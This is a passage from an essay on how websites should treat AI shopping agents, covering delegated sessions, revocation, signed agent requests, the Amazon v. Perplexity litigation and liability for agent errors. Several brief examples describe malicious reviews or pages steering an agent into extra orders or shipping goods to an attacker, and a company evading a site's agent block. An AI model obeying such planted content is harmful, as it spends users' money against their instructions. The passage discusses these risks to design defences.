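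Hossen supplied the permitted values in advance, so a real service would have a harder job. In some runs, a simple program extracted them from the task, but it recognised only two forms of request. A program that handled ordinary language would make mistakes, either blocking wanted actions or permitting unwanted ones. Even without mistakes, some requests would fail. If a user asked the agent to "complete any pending setup tasks", the gate would reject a legitimate address on the page, and the user would have to repeat the request with the address included.

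The service would also need a signal that an agent was using the session, and it would have to receive the permitted values through a channel that web pages couldn't alter. With the gate alone, the agent's session would still have full rights everywhere else on the site. A delegated session would extend the same kind of check to every action.

### Ending the session and undoing what it granted

A delegated session lets the user end the agent's access without signing out. The paper shop might list "paper-agent" on the account's security page, next to the user's laptop and phone. If the user clicks "End access", the shop marks the agent's record as revoked and refuses the agent's next request. The user's sessions continue because they have separate records. If the agent had been using the user's browser and cookie, ending that session would have signed both of them out.

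Revoking access doesn't cancel actions already under way. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that submits a purchase but receives no reply. If the user then revokes the agent's access, the shop will refuse another attempt, but it may already have completed the first. The user has to check the order history to find out. Revocation also can't recall information the agent has already sent.

An agent may also place a duplicate order if the shop's reply to the first goes missing. Many services prevent this by giving each order an identifier and ignoring a second request with the same one. But the agent may start again with a different box of paper, and that order would have a different identifier. The delegated session's limit of one order would still block it, provided the shop counted the first order as soon as it arrived. If two agents were working on the task, the shop would also need to count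 their orders together, or each could buy a box.

The effects of an agent's actions may outlast its session. If the agent connects an outside invoicing app to the shop account, the app has its own access and could still be reading orders months after the agent's session expires. An email forwarding rule, a shared file or a saved delivery address can also remain. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes having permission for each action from having only the access needed over the whole life of a task. An agent that leaves unused permissions behind can meet the first standard but fail the second.

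The shop could record which session created each of these grants to make them easy to undo. When the user ends the agent's access, the shop would show a list such as "connected Invoice Helper" and "added a delivery address", with a button to remove each. Removing everything automatically would be quicker after an attack, but it could disconnect an app the user wanted. VERA, a system described by Zhou and Zhang, handles a similar problem among agents that share work. When a user withdraws one agent's authority, any agent that depended on it loses access unless it also has permission from another source.

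Expiry protects users who forget to revoke access. The right session length depends on the task, and ten minutes might be enough for the paper order. But a session that short may expire while the agent waits for the user to solve a CAPTCHA, and the user then has to issue a new session.

### Prototypes, drafts and reasons to adopt them

OAuth is already widely used, though mainly for programming interfaces. The systems built for agents are at an earlier stage. ceLLMate and Kim and Kim's website are open-source prototypes, MiniScope is a research system tested with simulated requests, and Hossen's gate ran on a test server. Hossen also cites the Agent Authorization Envelope, an Internet-Draft from September 2026 that proposes a format for an agent's permissions. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and this one is not yet a standard.

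Meng and colleagues expect websites to publish agent sitemaps because developers want to protect their users and already write similar files, such as instructions for search engines. This may be too optimistic, because agent sitemaps could spread as slowly as encrypted connections, which took about two decades to reach a majority of websites. Meng and colleagues themselves cite that delay as a reason not to expect special interfaces for agents soon.

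A small shop may have little financial reason to support delegated sessions. Suppose it receives 1,000 orders from agents each month, 2% are wrong and each mistake costs the shop $10. Even if delegated sessions prevented every mistake, the shop would save only $200 a month, so any substantial programming work would take years to pay for itself. A bank has more reason to support them, since one mistaken transfer could cost thousands of dollars.

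Agent vendors could make delegated sessions more attractive to shops. A vendor might let its agent complete small orders unattended at shops that enforce a spending limit, but require the user to submit the order everywhere else. Shops with delegated sessions would then be more convenient and might win more orders. A shared standard would also help, because a shop could build one login for all agents.

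Liability rules could be a stronger incentive. A shop would have a direct reason to build limited sessions if it otherwise had to refund unauthorised purchases by agents. Such a rule would be hard on small shops, though, and might lead some to refuse agents altogether. Checkout software providers could spread the cost by building limited sessions into products that many shops already use.

### Whether sites could use narrow sessions against rivals

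A website that issues delegated sessions also decides which agents receive them and what those agents can do. A shop with its own shopping assistant could let it search, compare and buy, but allow rival agents only to view past orders. The shop could call this a safety measure, and users might not realise that a rival agent would have found them a lower price.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that people who can use a service themselves should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent. They say a website should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and in the least restrictive way. The website should also disclose how it treats agents, and agents should say whom they work for. Under these principles, the paper shop could limit how many requests an agent sends per minute if heavy traffic was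 slowing the site, but it could not block price comparisons just because they cost it sales.

Zhang and Xu reach a more conditional view using an economic model of the user, the agent's provider and the platform. If the platform can veto any agent, users and providers will invest too little in useful automation, because the platform could block the agent after they had done the work. But if users can bring in any agent, the provider may spend too little on safety, because some of the harm would fall on the platform and other people.

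One proposed compromise is to certify agents. A platform could not refuse a certified agent just for being automated, but it could refuse one that didn't keep records, respect traffic limits or let the user revoke access, among other requirements. In simulations, this did better than giving either side complete control, though the simulations illustrate the model and don't estimate what would happen in a real market. Much would also depend on who issued the certificates, because an expensive process could exclude small developers as effectively as a platform's veto.

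The objection is a good reason to control how sites use delegated sessions. It is a weak reason to keep giving agents full access, because sites can already try to block agents without offering a narrower session. A shop that does offer one will find it harder to argue that every outside agent is too dangerous to admit.

The user should choose the limits wherever possible, and the shop should enforce them. In the paper order, the customer would set the $50 maximum and could raise it for a larger purchase. If the shop added other restrictions, it should publish them and apply them equally to its own assistant. A shop that let its own assistant change delivery addresses but barred rival assistants from doing so would have to explain why the rivals were more dangerous.

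## Whether a website can recognise and refuse its user's agent

To limit or refuse a customer's agent, a shop first has to detect it. An agent working in the customer's own browser sends requests from the same software and internet address as the customer, with the same session cookie.

Every browser also sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser and its version. A developer could add the agent's name to this line, but the shop can't check whether the line is true. The shop can also look for behaviour that seems automated, such as clicks at very regular intervals, but this causes many false alarms when agents are rare. Suppose agents make 100 of a shop's 10,000 daily visits, and its software flags 90% of them but also 2% of human visitors. It would flag 90 agents and 198 people. If the shop turned away every flagged visitor, more than two-thirds of them would be people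 shopping for themselves.

A cloud agent is easier to spot because its requests come from a data centre, although some people's traffic also passes through one, for example when they use a VPN.

### Signed requests

A provider can remove the guesswork by having its agent sign each request. ChatGPT's cloud browser does this with Web Bot Auth, a way for automated visitors to identify themselves that uses the HTTP Message Signatures standard. If the agent were looking for printer paper, its request might include these lines:

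```
GET /products/a4-paper HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: "https://chatgpt.com"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;keyid="example-key";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k3Jq...:
```

The `Signature-Agent` line names the signer. `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, here the shop's host name (`@authority`) and the signer's name. It also gives a start and end time five minutes apart. The last line, shortened here, is the signature, which the provider calculates with a private key. The shop downloads the matching public key from a fixed address on chatgpt.com and uses it to check the signature. A thief who copied this signature couldn't use it at another shop or after the five minutes.

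Many shops won't have to write code to verify the signatures. OpenAI says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which host websites or filter their traffic, do this automatically.

A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT, but not that the user approved the action. If a malicious review misled the agent into ordering ten boxes of paper, that order would have a valid signature too. The shop would still rely on the session cookie to know whose account to charge.

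A site can use the same signature to admit an agent or to refuse it. An agent that identifies itself may therefore lose access to a shop that a competitor's unidentified agent can still use. Akamai and HUMAN list the cloud browser under the name of the retired ChatGPT agent, so a site that blocked the old product by name may also be blocking its replacement.

Signing is harder for an agent on the user's own computer. If every copy of a browser extension contained the provider's private key, anyone who installed the extension could try to extract the key and sign requests as that provider.

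### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over an agent that did not identify itself. Before Perplexity released Comet in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Comet's agent, the Assistant, used the store anyway, and Perplexity chose not to identify it in the user-agent string.

According to Amazon's complaint, the company put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that bypassed it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to get past the barrier.

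On November 4, 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, the district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Perplexity's agent from customers' accounts while the case continued. The judge, who had earlier indicated that the decision was close, found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation even if the customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

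The injunction never took full effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17. A three-judge panel cancelled it on August 4. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the panel's ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

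Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The district court appears not to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

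### Why the court decided that the user was accessing Amazon

The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and the panel had to decide who was accessing Amazon's. Its opinion, by Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, turns on how Comet works:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
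3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the page.
4. The user's browser carries them out and sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith took this account of the system largely from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system. Smith concluded that the user enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter it merely by exchanging screenshots and instructions with the user's computer. The Assistant itself could not violate the CFAA, because the law applies to people and companies, and Smith considered the Assistant a tool.

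Amazon argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if the messages pass through the user's computer (MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025)). This objection is serious because a customer may type one sentence and Perplexity's model then chooses every click. According to a report on Stockopedia, another judge on the panel, Eric Tung, suggested at the June hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

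Smith answered partly with the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, customers who asked it to shop there might be guilty of helping.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks. It sent promotional messages through its users' Facebook accounts and kept sending them after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even if users had voluntarily shared their login details.

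Smith did not overturn that decision. He noted that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed without discussion that the company was accessing Facebook's computers, and had focused on whether it had permission. Perplexity's favoured precedent was also an imperfect match, because it involved a browser extension that passively copied data Facebook had already sent to users, whereas the Assistant appears to do more.

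### What the ruling left open

The panel decided only that, on the early evidence, Amazon was unlikely to prove access under the two hacking laws. It did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or could be liable under other laws for the Assistant's actions. Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers.

The ruling also did not require Amazon to admit any agent. On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. A customer who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violated the Conditions of Use the customer had agreed to. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

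Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so its requests come from Meta's computers. The panel did not discuss cloud agents, and its reasoning may protect them less because they involve a step that Smith found missing in Comet's case. Smith left open whether a company's control of an agent could mean that the company itself gained access.

In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, describes two older cases that support different conclusions. In *Cablevision*, a company offered customers a remote video recorder, and the court held that the customers, rather than the company, made the copies because they had pressed the button. A cloud agent's provider could argue the same about its customers. But in 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software that brokers used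 to buy scarce tickets. The facts are unclear, but Goldman's understanding is that RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks.

Goldman also asks whether Amazon could bring claims against the customers, now that the court has identified them as the ones accessing its computers. A shop may not want to sue its customers, but it could suspend their accounts for breaking its terms. A customer who uses an agent against those terms risks losing access to past orders and any stored balance, even if the agent does nothing wrong.

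### The case for the site's right to refuse

A site has to protect its customers' accounts, which it can't easily do if software hides what it is. In its letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. It also accused Perplexity of interfering with Amazon's security work by hiding the agent. A shop that can recognise agents could watch their orders more closely for fraud, or quickly stop all the agents if someone discovers a serious flaw.

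An agent can also leave out parts of the service a shop has designed. Amazon complained that Comet did not offer customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery, which can mean faster delivery and fewer shipments. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision on whether to take part.

The security argument is reasonable, given how often researchers have misled browser agents, but Amazon's evidence did not persuade the panel. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Smith also thought Amazon had weak evidence of a worse shopping experience, since customers had chosen to use the Assistant.

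The comparison with food delivery fits a service that takes orders from the public better than it fits an agent in a customer's own account. A restaurant has no agreement with the delivery app's customers, whereas Amazon has already agreed to let this customer view their orders and buy goods.

### The case for the user's choice of agent

Perplexity argues that customers should be able to choose their own tools. It said that Comet stores login details on the user's computer and never on Perplexity's servers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It also accused Amazon of prioritising advertising. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and advertisements have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the product its user usually buys.

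Amazon also has its own shopping assistants. Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon was trying to stifle competition in order to promote those tools (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). A commercial motive is a good reason not to let Amazon be the only judge of its security concerns, though it doesn't disprove them.

Amazon's reading of the hacking laws could have effects beyond shopping. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that this reading would discourage journalism and public-interest research. Journalists and researchers use automated tools to study websites, often without the website's approval.

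### A presumption that users may delegate

Under Pattison and colleagues' principle, people who can use a service themselves should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent, and a website that refuses the agent should have to justify the refusal. The paper shop's customer already has permission to view past orders and buy more. The shop normally has no complaint if the customer asks a colleague to press the buttons, or uses a screen reader because they can't see the page. An agent placing the same order gives the customer no new right against the shop, so the shop should have to explain what makes the agent different.

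One objection is that some permissions are personal. A gym member can't send a friend in their place, even though the friend would only use the equipment the member has paid to use. But the gym set its price assuming that each membership serves one person. The presumption allows a refusal for a reason like this, but not one based only on the customer's use of a tool.

A harder objection is that the server belongs to the shop, and owners don't usually have to justify whom they admit. Goldman accepts that website operators need the power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more of it than they need. If they can enforce any restriction in their terms, people would have to check the terms of every site they visit or risk serious legal trouble for ordinary browsing.

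The presumption is strongest for a task like the paper order, where the customer could do the same thing by hand and the shop gets an ordinary sale. It is weaker for an agent that refuses to identify itself, because the shop can't apply even a fair limit on how many requests it sends. Requiring agents to identify themselves would be reasonable if sites also had to give a specific reason for refusing one, since otherwise identification would mostly make agents easier to block.

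### Who pays when the agent is wrong

If the agent orders ten $30 boxes of paper instead of one, the user spends $270 too much. The easiest remedy is to return nine boxes. If the shop doesn't accept returns, the user, the shop, the card issuer or the agent's vendor has to bear the loss.

Vendors' terms tend to leave responsibility with the user, as Google's do for Gemini in Chrome, but they may not settle every claim. A court could find a vendor negligent, for example, if the vendor knew of a flaw and didn't fix it. Smith expressly did not decide whether Perplexity was liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

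Card protections don't fit this case well because they were written for theft by people. In the United States, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. Use is unauthorised if another person made it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A user who told the agent to buy paper gave it some authority, so the card issuer may treat the extra boxes as a dispute with the shop rather than fraud. The user has a better argument that the use was unauthorised if a malicious page made the agent send a laptop to an attacker, but the law does not mention AI agents.

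The reasoning that helped Perplexity could hurt its customers. If the agent is only a tool and the user is the one accessing the shop, a card issuer might argue that the user also made the purchase. The August ruling concerns only the hacking laws, so it doesn't decide that question.

The user may also have trouble proving that a local agent, and not the user, placed the order. A signed request would show that the agent placed it, but showing that the order exceeded the user's instructions would also require a record of those instructions, such as the $50 limit in a delegated session.
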